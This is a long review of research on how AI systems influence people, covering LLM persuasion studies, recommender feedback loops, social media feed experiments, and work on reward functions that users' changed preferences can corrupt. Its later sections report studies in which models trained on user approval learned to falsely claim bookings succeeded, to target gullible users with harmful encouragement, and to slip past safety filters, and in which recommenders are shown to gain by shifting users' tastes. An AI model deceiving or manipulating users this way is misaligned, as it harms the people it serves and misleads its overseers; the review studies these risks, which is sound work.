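Some differences in how easily people are persuaded are predictable. Jones and colleagues combined their experiments and estimated that the model would talk 82% of people out of a correct answer if they were 50% confident in it, and 60% if they were 90% confident. People who said they enjoyed effortful thinking were harder to persuade, but people who claimed expertise in the subject were not. The model was more successful when its first message included flattery, but the researchers did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have been the cause.

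Such averages leave most of the variation unexplained. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 argue against each participant's initial view of a claim such as "Social media are making people stupid". Participants reported their belief after every message, not only before and after the conversation. In a comparison group, people rated one claim while discussing something unrelated, such as whether dogs are better than cats. This was a good design, but the group had only nine members.

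The researchers sorted 84 conversations about the social media claim into two groups. In 44 of them, people moved about 4 points out of 100 towards GPT-5's side. In the other 40, they moved about 44 points, mostly early on, before drifting partly back. The average across all 84 is about 23 points, far from the typical shift in either group. But the sorting method would have produced two groups even from a smooth spread of reactions, so the result is better evidence of wide variation than of two types of person.

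Moore and colleagues then built a simulated person whose beliefs form a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities. One node is the claim under discussion, and the others are beliefs that bear on it. A language model splits each persuasive message into separate arguments and estimates three things for each: which beliefs it addresses, in which direction it pushes, and how strongly. An argument in favour of a belief multiplies the odds of that belief by

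1 + f × u,

where f is the argument's strength, adjusted for the kind of rhetoric that sways this simulated person, and u, from 0 to 1, is how clearly it supports the belief. An argument against a belief divides the odds by the same kind of factor. A language model then writes the simulated person's reply.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that somebody thinks there is a 40% chance that short videos damage attention. They would give the social media claim an 80% chance if that were true and 40% if it were false, so they give the claim 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 56%. An argument with f = 0.5 and u = 1 multiplies the odds of the first belief by 1.5, which raises its probability from 40% to 50%. This strong argument raises the probability of the social media claim by only 4 points, to 60%, because the person's other reasons have not changed.

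Moore and colleagues tested the model by giving it real participants' starting beliefs and comparing the final beliefs it produced with those of the participants. They combined its errors on the claim itself, on the related beliefs and on the changes in those related beliefs.

| Source of the prediction | Average error, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 14.3 |
| Language model told about the network | 14.5 |
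| Ordinary language model | 14.5 |
| Real people with similar starting beliefs | 15.1 |

The network came first by a fifth of a point, on a single claim, and the researchers call this a pilot signal. An error of 14 points is also large when half the people moved by about 4 points. The ranking did not include a forecast that everybody would end where they started, which is what a system that forgets its own influence would predict. The ranking therefore cannot show how much modelling that influence improves the forecast.

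The network did better on a different check, in which the researchers replaced GPT-5 with a persuader that only repeated that the claim was true or false. The ordinary language model, playing the person, shifted more in response to this repetition than to GPT-5's arguments, while the network shifted less. No human participants faced the repetitive persuader, but the network's reaction fits Jones and colleagues' finding that a bare answer persuades far fewer people than a conversation. Earlier tests found that language models often miss an agent's effect on people, and this one shows that they can also react to the wrong features of what an agent says.

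### Effects over weeks and months

Most of these experiments measured beliefs within minutes. A few trials, mainly of chatbots for health and well-being, have followed people for longer. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), people had one session with a chatbot that helped them rethink a breakup, while a control group only filled in surveys. Immediately afterwards, 61.7% of the chatbot group and 19.3% of the control group reported a sudden insight. A week later, the figures were 55.7% and 22.8% among those who replied. The reported benefit lasted at least a week, though people who found the session useless may have been less likely to reply.

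*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) followed students at several institutions for a semester, comparing those who used a well-being AI with those who did not. Loneliness fell in both groups but at different speeds, and only that difference could be the AI's effect. Without the control group, a developer might have credited the AI with the whole fall. Negative mood did not differ between the groups.

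People's actions can also change without a matching change in their beliefs. In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), people who used an activity-coaching chatbot reported about 67 more daily steps for each day they had been enrolled, but their intention to follow the advice and their confidence in their own ability did not rise significantly. A coach that tracked only users' stated plans would have missed the increase in reported walking. The study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so better weather could have caused the trend. Time also explained only 5% of the variation in steps, so the trend is a poor predictor of any one person's steps.

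Five short conversations in one sitting cannot show whether influence builds up, fades or reverses over months of use. Users may come to trust an assistant that has been right about their own affairs, or learn to discount its advice, as the drivers in repeated encounters learned to resist a merging car. Outside an experiment, users choose when to ask, what to ask and when to stop, whereas paid participants may keep talking to a chatbot they would otherwise have abandoned. Jones and colleagues offered no reward for correct answers, so their participants had little to lose by giving in to the chatbot.

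Longer studies have other problems. A seven-week randomised trial of a nutrition chatbot, *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025), sent participants daily reminders and weekly vouchers, which could themselves change what people ate. The chatbot also lost access to their food diaries for a time, and the researchers had to retrain one of its models. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) surveyed people again four weeks after their final interview, to see which effects remained once the daily task had ended. It also waited until the end to ask for their conversations with the companion chatbot Replika, because people who expect researchers to read their messages may write differently.

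## Recommender systems in simulation and on live platforms

A recommender system influences people mainly by choosing what they see, which it can do every day for years, and it learns from what they do next. It shows a user a short list of items, records which one the user picks, and retrains on its records. The pick shows only that the user preferred that item to the others on the list. If the system treats the pick as evidence that the user prefers the item to everything else in the catalogue, it fails to account for how its own selection of the list affected the choice.

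Krauth and colleagues point out that retraining usually pools the records from every round as if the rounds were independent. They would be independent only if the system recommended at random. Otherwise, the list of recommendations in the fifth round depends on the ratings from the first four.

### Two viewers who come to look alike

In the film example described earlier, the system shows only dramas to viewer A, who likes drama and horror, and viewer B, who likes drama and science fiction. Suppose viewers give five stars to a genre they like and one star to any other. After 100 rounds, the two records are identical, each with 100 five-star dramas, so no analysis of them can tell the viewers apart. A system that recommended at random would soon show both viewers a science fiction film, which only B would rate highly.

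Few real systems are this extreme. As an invented example, suppose the system shows each viewer a drama 80% of the time and each of the other two genres 10% of the time.

| Genre | Times shown | A's rating | B's rating | Weight per rating | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drama | 80 | 5 | 5 | 1.25 | 100 |
| Horror | 10 | 5 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Science fiction | 10 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 100 |

The viewers agree about one of the three genres, but 80% of their ratings are for that genre, so a model fitted to the raw records will tend to treat them as similar. Krauth and colleagues correct this by dividing each rating's influence on the model by the probability that the system would show that item, given its estimates at the time. A drama rating counts 1/0.8 = 1.25 times and a horror rating 1/0.1 = 10 times. Every genre gets the same total weight, so the measured agreement falls from 80% to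 one third.

Weighting the records gives an estimate of an interventional prediction, P(rating | do(recommend)). Under an intervention, the choice of film doesn't depend on the system's earlier estimates, and the weights make the records resemble ones collected that way. Unlike the human drivers in the merging example, a recommender can record the exact probability of each choice it makes.

The method depends on several assumptions:

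- Past ratings affect new recommendations only through the system's estimates of users' tastes.
- The system has some chance of showing every item to every user in at least one round.
- A user would respond to an item in the same way in any round.
- Showing an item to one user does not affect ratings of other items, or other users' ratings, in that round.

The system that shows only dramas fails the second condition because it has no ratings of other films to weight. A system that showed horror films once in 10,000 rounds would meet the condition, but each horror rating would count 10,000 times, so one careless click could distort the estimate.

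In a simulation with 3,000 users and 1,000 items, weighting cut the mean squared error of the predicted ratings from 2.00 to 1.82, compared with 1.90 for the best earlier correction. Krauth and colleagues also tested whether the feedback loop makes different users' recommendations more alike. It did in one simulated environment, and weighting reduced the effect. The other environment copied one that Chaney and colleagues had used to show that feedback loops make users more alike. There, the system with the loop gave less similar recommendations than a system trained on randomly chosen items, so similar recommendations don't prove that there is a feedback loop.

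### When the tastes themselves change

So far neither viewer's taste has changed, and the errors have come from the records. If a year of dramas leaves viewer A bored by horror, the third assumption fails, and a model that averages A's old five-star ratings with new one-star ratings will be wrong about both periods. Krauth and colleagues note that the same weights could be used with a model in which tastes vary over time. Such a model could be right about A's present taste, but it would not show that the recommender had caused the change.

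An operator could tell the two problems apart by showing A a few randomly chosen horror films. Five-star ratings would mean that the records were biased, and one-star ratings that A's taste had changed. To find out whether the recommender was responsible, the operator would have to compare A with similar viewers randomly assigned to a different policy. Better weights or more varied recommendations can correct biased records. But if a system changes people's tastes, somebody has to decide which changes are acceptable, and the operator has to predict those changes before choosing a policy.

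Both problems can occur together. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) analyses a recommender that assumes fixed tastes while its users' tastes move towards whatever it recommends. Under some conditions the system still learns the users' tastes correctly, much as retraining can converge on a forecast that comes true, but its recommendations have partly shaped those tastes. The more the system favours items that already seem to do well over items it knows little about, the more it can push users' tastes towards extremes.

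### Forecasting a change in tastes before it happens

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose that operators forecast how a new recommender would change users' preferences before they deploy it. They train a model on logged data to estimate a user's next preferences from the user's past lists and choices. An assumed rule converts these preferences into a probability for each item on the next list, and the model learns by comparing those probabilities with real choices. To test a new policy, the operator uses it to generate a list, draws a simulated choice, adds both to the user's history and repeats. The result is an interventional prediction of the user's preferences under the new policy. It is more reliable if the logs come from many different policies.

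Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, because users' true tastes are known only in a simulation. A taste was a direction on a circle, and users' tastes started near 130°. At each step, users moved towards tastes they expected the recommender to satisfy, while giving some weight to their existing tastes. The researchers made users' choices less random around 80° and 270°, so a recommender could get more engagement from users whose tastes had moved there.

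Each recommender received three scores, for how well its items suited users' tastes at the time, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations. Some recommenders considered only the next choice, and others planned for long-term engagement. The penalised versions were trained on all three scores, not only the first.

| Recommender | Current tastes | Initial tastes | Tastes under random recommendations | Total |
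|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next choice only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Next choice only, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The ordinary long-term recommender got the most engagement by pushing users' tastes to one part of the circle, where they consumed items they would not have liked before. The recommender that considered only the next choice also changed users' tastes, though less. The penalty prevented most of the change, but engagement was about 30% lower than with the ordinary long-term recommender.

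The penalised long-term recommender's high total is unsurprising, since it was trained on that total. In a more informative test, both recommenders were trained using only the learned user model, as a real operator would have to do. The penalised recommender then scored 15.52 with the true simulated users, and the unpenalised one scored 3.36. The learned model had predicted 7.17 for the unpenalised recommender, more than twice its true score. The model ranked the two recommenders correctly but underestimated how far the unpenalised one would move users from their earlier tastes.

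These numbers do not measure how much real recommenders change people. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which a long-term recommender would act on its incentive to manipulate users, and that real settings may differ. Random recommendations are also a debatable standard for how tastes would develop naturally, because people do not choose films at random.

### A simulation of what people buy and hear

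In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) started from real records instead of invented tastes, using the Amazon purchases of 1,021 people and the listening histories of 366 users of the music service Last.fm. They then simulated two years of further choices with eight recommenders, each retrained every month.

For each choice, a simulated user picks from the recommender's top 20 items with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate. Otherwise the user picks from a set made up of 40% generally popular items, 40% the user's own past favourites and 20% items new to the user. The simulations used adoption rates of 0, 20, 50, 80 and 100%.

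The Gini coefficient measures concentration. It is 0 if people consume every item equally often and approaches 1 if a few items account for almost everything. With the recommender SpectralCF, the coefficient for all Amazon purchases together rose from 0.71 at zero adoption to 0.95 at full adoption. Raising adoption from 20% to 80% increased purchases of coffee, the most popular item, by 36% and cut purchases of electrical outlets by 86%. With three of the recommenders, the average overlap between two users' purchases more than doubled between zero and full adoption. On Last.fm, the overlap rose by at most about 15%, so the same recommenders can have very different effects on different catalogues.

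Over the two years, each individual's consumption became more concentrated at every adoption rate. At the end of that period, however, Last.fm users with higher adoption rates had spread their listening more evenly than those with lower rates, and many Amazon users showed a weaker effect in the same direction. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that this apparent gain in diversity is illusory and that the feedback loop erodes diversity over time.

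The results at a zero adoption rate cast doubt on that conclusion. Simulated users who never follow a recommendation are outside the recommender's influence, yet their consumption narrowed too. The user model is a likely cause, because it keeps offering people their past favourites and whatever is popular. Isolating the recommender's effect requires comparing simulations with different adoption rates at the same date, and in that comparison recommendations mostly made individual consumption more even. More even consumption does not necessarily mean that users explored new items. With SpectralCF on Last.fm, they mainly redistributed their listening among artists they already knew.

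Barlacchi and colleagues cite work by Zeng and colleagues in which changing the rule for how users choose significantly altered the predicted diversity. These results, like those from the tests with simulated drivers, therefore depend on how the simulated people choose.

### Clicks that would have happened anyway

Data from live platforms can help check how strongly recommenders influence people. Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, studied 23 million visits to Amazon product pages by 2.1 million people. About 30% of the visits came from clicks on recommendations. But somebody who looks at winter gloves and clicks on a recommended hat might have searched for a hat anyway. Counting every such click as an effect of the recommender overstates its influence, the opposite of the error in the film example.

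To separate the two kinds of click, the researchers looked for products whose traffic suddenly jumped while direct visits to the products recommended beside them stayed steady. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a book's page normally gets 100 visits a day, and 12 of those visitors click through to a second book. The author appears on television, and the page gets 1,100 visits and 42 clicks. Searches for the second book have not increased, so the recommendation probably caused the 30 extra clicks from the 1,000 extra visits, a rate of 3%. At that rate, the recommendation causes about 3 of the 12 clicks on a normal day, and the other 9 come from people already interested in both books.

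Sharma and colleagues estimated a rate of about 3% across more than 4,000 such products and concluded that at least 75% of recommendation clicks would probably have happened anyway. Applied to the whole site, their estimate implies that recommendations caused about 8% of page views. An earlier experiment by Belluf and colleagues, which randomised whether 600,000 users of a Latin American shopping site saw recommendations, found a similar effect. Recommendations raised page views by 5–9%.

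The Amazon estimate covers only the list headed "Customers who bought this also bought", which was the same for every visitor. Products with sudden jumps in traffic were more popular than average, and many were ebooks. The method also over-represented products with less interesting recommendations, which lowers the estimate. But if Amazon had removed every recommendation, people would have searched more, so the effect of the whole system may be smaller than these figures. Neither study measured whether recommendations changed anyone's tastes.

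### Experiments on real feeds

Researchers have measured changes in opinion mainly on social media. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta altered the Facebook and Instagram feeds of randomly chosen users. Some users saw posts newest first instead of in the algorithm's order, some saw fewer reshared posts, and others saw fewer posts from like-minded sources. None of these changes had a detectable effect on political polarisation.

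An experiment on X suggests one reason. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithm's feed or a chronological feed of accounts they followed, for about seven weeks in 2023. Because 76% had already been using the algorithm's feed and the rest had not, the researchers could measure the effects of turning it on and turning it off. The table gives those effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people ordinarily differ.

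| Outcome | Algorithm turned on | Algorithm turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative views on policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Conservative share of accounts followed | +0.17 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and hostility to the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Turning the algorithm on changed opinions, but turning it off did not change them back. For example, 25% of those who switched to the algorithm considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The test of turning the algorithm off had three times as many participants, so a small sample cannot explain why it found no effect.

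Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed users more posts by conservative activists, and some users followed those activists and still saw their posts in the chronological feed. Among users who had previously chosen the chronological feed, seven weeks with the algorithm raised the conservative share of the posts that feed would show them by 9 percentage points. A system that treated the list of followed accounts as the user's own taste would mistake its past influence for a fixed trait.

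This would also explain why people who stopped using Facebook in a 2018 experiment became less polarised, while changing the feed's ranking in 2020 had no such effect. Leaving the platform ends exposure to followed accounts as well as to the algorithm. However, the X users who had chosen the chronological feed may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not measure, and may have been easier to influence.

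Other experiments changed the ranking instead of turning it off. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to show X users more or fewer posts expressing hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes. About a week of this changed the gap between users' warmth towards their own party and the other party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

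*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) extended this method to 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US election. Five new rankings promoted material such as constructive posts, reliable news or posts that both parties would value. Together they reduced the gap in warmth by 1.5 points and an overall index of polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The researchers compare the 1.5-point reduction with about two and a half years of the long-term rise in American polarisation.

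The experiment found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for political violence. With ten main outcomes, at least one would pass the usual 5% significance test about 40% of the time if none of the effects were real and the outcomes were independent. The result for polarisation is more credible than that calculation suggests, because the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues and an earlier one by Levy had found reductions of 2.1 and 1.0 points.

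The new rankings cut daily use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes and of Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but raised use of X by 0.32 minutes. If X was ranking posts to maximise time spent, its own ranking was not the best available, although X may have had other aims.

### Why the simulated effects are larger

The simulations and the feed experiments conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. The simulations track which items people consume or prefer, while the feed experiments mostly record answers to questions about politics. A person can watch quite different videos without changing their mind about immigration. The feed experiments also cannot observe tastes directly, so they provide little evidence about the kind of drift Carroll and colleagues simulated.

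The field experiments may have been too short. In its account of the X experiment, the University of St.Gallen suggests that party loyalty may take much longer to shift than opinions on current issues. But the polarisation results do not show a steadily growing effect. Six months of new rankings changed the gap in warmth no more than about a week of reranking had, although the rankings differed. Stray and colleagues add that users usually adjust to a new ranking within about three months, so they probably measured its lasting effect. Timing may matter more than length, since most participants had used these feeds for years, and on X the clearest effects appeared in people who had been avoiding the algorithm.

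Effects on whole populations are harder to dismiss. *Opinion dynamics* (2025) notes that changing a feed alters how people interact as well as what each person sees. In the field experiments, a few thousand people got a new ranking, while their friends and the politicians and journalists they followed stayed on the old one. If a platform changed everyone's ranking, those politicians and journalists would have a reason to post differently. Stray and colleagues expect this to increase the benefit of their rankings, but their experiment could not test it.

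Small changes in individual behaviour can also add up to a large collective effect. Suppose 1,000 shoppers each make 20 purchases, spread evenly over 1,000 products, so that each product sells 20 times. If a recommender leads every shopper to switch one purchase to the same product, each shopper's basket changes by 5%, but that product's sales rise about fiftyfold. An experiment comparing individual shoppers would measure only a small effect. To detect the concentration that Barlacchi and colleagues simulated, a platform would have to randomise whole regions or separate markets.

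Influence may also be weaker than the simulations assume. Carroll and colleagues' simulated users get all their content from the recommender, while real people also find things through friends, habit and search. On Amazon, about 30% of page views came through recommendations, and perhaps 8% happened because of them. In the simulated Amazon market, concentration under SpectralCF rose roughly in a straight line with adoption. Treating the page-view shares as rough adoption rates gives a Gini coefficient of about 0.78 at 30% and 0.73 at 8%, compared with 0.71 with no adoption and 0.95 with full adoption. Page views are not purchases, but most of the simulated increase occurs at adoption rates well above 30%.

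Weak influence is thus a good explanation for shopping sites where people arrive knowing what they want, but a less convincing one for feeds that choose nearly everything a user sees. Sustained exposure can change political views. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) reports an experiment in which young Americans were rewarded for following progressive-minded video creators, and their policy attitudes moved left. A comparison group that followed non-political creators helped separate the effect of the content from the effect of extra time online. A recommender that leads people to follow such creators could have a similar effect, and the X experiment suggests that turning the recommender off afterwards would not undo it.

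## Training a system on reactions it has caused

The recommenders in the last section learned from clicks and follows that they had partly caused. Developers can also leave a system's influence on people out of its training rule. For example, they might train a chatbot to earn high ratings while treating each user's judgement as fixed. The chatbot can then earn a higher rating by giving a better answer or by changing what the user considers a good answer. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever scored well, so it strengthens both kinds of reply, even if the chatbot never forecasts its own influence. The system acquires an influence incentive because its designers left that influence out.

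### Preferences that the system can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem by extending the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning. A *reward function* scores each action in each situation, and most methods use one fixed function to represent what a person wants. In the paper, the score is R_θ(s, a, s′), where the system takes action a in situation s, situation s′ follows, and θ is the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and mood. The action can change θ as well as the situation, so the same action can get a different score later.

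In the main example, an AI system can show a man called Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. Showing the content makes Bob a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his original views.

| Bob's state of mind | Score for showing the content | Score for doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Original views | −100 | +10 |
| Conspiracy theorist | +100 | −100 |

The first exposure scores −100 because Bob still has his original views, and every later one scores +100. The number of steps over which a system adds up its score is called its horizon. Over a horizon of H steps, a system that always shows the content gets −100 + 100(H − 1) = 100H − 200 points, and a system that does nothing gets 10H. Doing nothing scores higher over one step (10 against −100) and two (20 against 0), but showing the content scores higher over three (100 against 30) and ten (800 against 100). The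 difference is 90H − 200, so converting Bob scores higher over any horizon of three steps or more.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general result about permanent changes in a person's state of mind. If a system can get a higher average score per step after such a change than it ever could without it, then with a long enough horizon it will cause the change, no matter how much doing so lowers its score at first.

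A short horizon is not a reliable remedy. Clickbait scores well immediately but leaves readers disillusioned, so a system that considers only the next click will choose it. A system with a longer horizon can take that disillusionment into account, and Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But a longer horizon can also reward slower kinds of influence, such as encouraging addictive use.

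Even if the scores are right, concluding that Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist assumes that points from his two states of mind are on the same scale and can be added together. The original Bob could also object more strongly as the horizon gets longer, and the converted Bob could raise his own scores in response, so the numbers would never settle. Carroll and colleagues chose the numbers themselves, so the example proves that such an incentive can exist but not that it is common.

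### Whose judgement should count

An obvious remedy is to score everything by Bob's initial preferences, which works if the developers ask him for them before he has seen any conspiracy content. If they ask him afterwards, the policy that scores best is to keep showing him that content, and to convert him again if he ever returns to his original views. Collecting new ratings may not help, because Bob would give the same ratings again if he had been kept in that state. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*.

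Judging a system by a person's initial preferences can also give it a reason to change that person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. An assistant judged by his initial preferences should push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would then rate his life at −10 at every step.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for choosing whose judgement counts. For each rule, the table shows what the best-scoring system would do if Bob starts with his original views.

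| Actions scored by | Bob | Derek | Reader who could get news or clickbait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences at each moment | Converts him | Leaves him alone | Clickbait at the last step only |
| Final preferences | Converts him | Pushes him until the last step | News |
| Initial preferences | Leaves him alone | Pushes him | Clickbait |
| Preferences he would have had without the system | Leaves him alone | Pushes him | Clickbait |
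| Current preferences, next step only | Leaves him alone | Pushes him | Clickbait |
| One set of preferences that the designers choose | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| Preferences at each moment, with any influence on them forbidden | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News |
| All possible preferences, none of which may prefer inaction | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News |

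The last two rules avoid harmful influence in all three cases, but only by choosing inaction every time (news counts as inaction because the reader would get it by default). Carroll and colleagues use the same scores in an example about an AI fitness coach. Its client, Diana, scores the first nudge to exercise at −100 when she is tired, and further nudges at +100 once she is energised. Both rules forbid the nudge. Because the scores are identical, no rule that uses only the scores can protect Bob and also let the coach nudge Diana, so somebody has to decide which changes are legitimate.

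Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight rules either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical. They reached this conclusion while assuming that designers know exactly how each action changes a person, which real designers do not know.

### Learners that change their own data

An influence incentive can also appear when developers change the training method but not the score. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrated this with two small tests and a simulated news service. The paper's term *auto-induced distributional shift* means a change in a system's data that the system itself causes.

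In the first test, a learner forecasts two random numbers at each step. Both are zero on average, so the best forecast for each is zero. But forecasting more than 0.5 for one of them makes the other exactly zero at the next step. If both normally have a variance of 1, forecasting zero for both gives an expected squared error of 2 per step. Forecasting just above 0.5 each time adds about 0.25 to the error on one number and removes the error of 1 on the other, for a total of about 1.25. The learner fails the test if it makes worse forecasts now to get easier data later.

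In the second test, the learner plays a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point in the current round and raises it by a full point in the next. The designers set the learner to maximise only the current round's score, so it should always defect.

Ordinary learners almost always passed. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners often failed under this method, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. Learners that happened to make their own later data easier scored better, so the method copied them, even though no single learner was planning ahead.

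Some failures instead came from mistakenly treating an action as evidence. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, so cooperation tends to accompany high scores. In the extreme case, where a learner always repeats its last move, its recorded scores are 0 points for cooperating and −½ for defecting, although defecting would earn half a point more in any given round. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each move from such records, failed even when learners did not copy each other. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating in about 80–90% of rounds.

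The simulated news service assumes that showing an article makes readers more interested in its topic, and that readers who dislike the top article visit less often. The recommender is trained only to predict clicks. Over 20 runs, population-based training raised its accuracy faster, but also changed readers' interests and the mix of readers faster. Usually only one type of reader was left after a few hundred steps. The additional shift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, so tests on a weak system might not reveal it. Because every recommender in the simulation changes its readers by design, the experiment shows that a training method can amplify influence but doesn't test whether real news services lose readers in this way. Moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none benefited from its own past influence, largely fixed the problem in the two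 small tests but not in the news service.

### Chatbots trained on users' approval

Krueger and colleagues warned that training on human feedback could reward a system for making people's preferences easier to satisfy. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, looked for such effects in language models. They started with a version of Meta's Llama 3 8B that its developers had already trained to be safe. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, who gave its replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and training then made approved replies more likely. The researchers repeated this until approval stopped rising, in four settings:

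- In therapy conversations, users wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and approved of encouragement. The model learned to encourage them.
- When users asked for a booking, the booking tool failed without their seeing it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip.
- Some users were unsure whether to try something harmful. If they tried it, they had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards. The model learned to leave out the risks, so more of them tried it.
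- In political conversations, the model learned to agree strongly with users, even on extreme views.

Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training, but the settings differ in what they show about influence. In the therapy and political conversations, the model mainly learned what users already approved of. In the booking setting, it got approval by giving users a false belief, and in the third setting it changed what they did and therefore how they felt afterwards. These were the only two settings where the model changed the users' judgement, which the training rule treated as fixed. Williams and colleagues call the third setting unrealistic because the harmful choice turned out well for the users.

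Even when only 2% of the therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Those users' profiles contained hints that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result also held without such hints. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original, and an average over all users would also hide the problem.

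Safety training did not reliably help. The harmful behaviour in the therapy setting persisted even when safety examples made up to 75% of the training data. In the booking setting, using another language model to filter out harmful conversations stopped the lies, but the trained model then steered users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

These experiments used only simulated users and conversations of one or two exchanges. In exploratory runs of up to ten steps, training was too unstable to produce noticeably more harm, so the experiments do not test the prediction that longer horizons favour influence. Williams and colleagues point to a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues in which training on feedback led models to convince real people that wrong answers were right.

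Later work on related problems includes *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), which studies misalignment in language models that compete for audiences and cites growing support for training models with simulated users. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that when evaluators make mistakes, an agent is guaranteed to generalise in undesirable ways if it can learn the pattern behind the mistakes and is capable enough to adapt to new situations. The 2% experiment plausibly illustrates this, since the model learned which users would approve of bad advice.

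### Ratings after the consequences

Someone who rates an answer just after reading it has to forecast how useful it will be, and the answer has already influenced that forecast. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, therefore show raters the consequences first. They describe the difference with two averages:

value in foresight = E[U(s)], with s drawn from b(s | z)

value in hindsight = E[U(s)], with s drawn from P(s).

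Here s is the true state of the world, such as whether a television has the screen a shopper needs, U is how well things turn out for the shopper, z is the rater's state of mind after the conversation, and b is what the rater then believes. A chatbot can raise the first value by making the rater too optimistic. In the second, s comes from a world model that does not receive the conversation as an input, so the chatbot can affect what the shopper buys but cannot change s. The world model may be inaccurate, but its errors do not depend on what the chatbot says, so the chatbot gains nothing by distorting the facts.

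Liang and colleagues trained shopping assistants to test this. A larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the shopper, simulated the outcome and gave the ratings. The outcome scored 0 if the shopper bought nothing, −1 for an unsuitable product, and up to 1 for a suitable one, depending on its price. An assistant based on Llama 2 7B and trained on immediate ratings reached a satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its shoppers' average outcome was −0.71. With hindsight ratings, satisfaction was 0.41 and the average outcome was 0.18. The outcome was still 0.12 when the assistant's own, weaker model simulated the consequences.

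The researchers then recruited 200 people to use two assistants based on Llama 3 8B, in ten shopping scenarios.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before seeing the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after seeing the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average outcome | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before they saw the outcome, people rated the two assistants almost equally. Yet those advised by the first did worse on average than if they had bought nothing. This is good evidence that immediate ratings can miss serious harm. It is weaker evidence for training on real people's hindsight ratings, because a language model supplied all the training ratings. Participants also chose from a short list of questions and received replies written in advance.

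In the human study, people who bought nothing got no further information, so their second rating could not reflect whether the assistant had talked them out of a suitable product. Training on such ratings might teach an assistant to discourage purchases, much as the booking assistant learned to discourage trips. To avoid this, raters would need to see what they had missed as well as what they got.

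Hindsight also has to cover enough of the future. Liang and colleagues show that stopping after N steps causes an error of at most γ^(N+1) × r/(1 − γ), where r is the range of possible scores at each step and γ is the weight given to each step relative to the one before. If r is 1 and γ is 0.9, the bound is 9 with no hindsight, 3.1 after ten steps and 0.05 after fifty. A shopper can check a television's resolution in a minute, but advice to leave a job may take years to judge. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture long chains of consequences.

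The hardest objection concerns people whose preferences have changed. Carroll and colleagues' earlier objection to judging a system by final preferences seems to apply here too. After a single exposure to conspiracy content, Bob rates it +100 in hindsight. Giving him accurate information about the consequences would not help, because he now approves of them. Hindsight ratings correct false expectations about a product, but they do not remove the system's reward for changing what somebody wants.

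Real outcomes can replace simulated ones in some tasks. *Future-as-Label* (2026) describes training a forecaster on events that have already happened, while giving it only information from before each event. The reward depends on what happened later, so a forecast gains nothing by being persuasive. The forecaster also cannot influence the events, because they are over. Advice is harder to train this way, because records cover only the advice people received.

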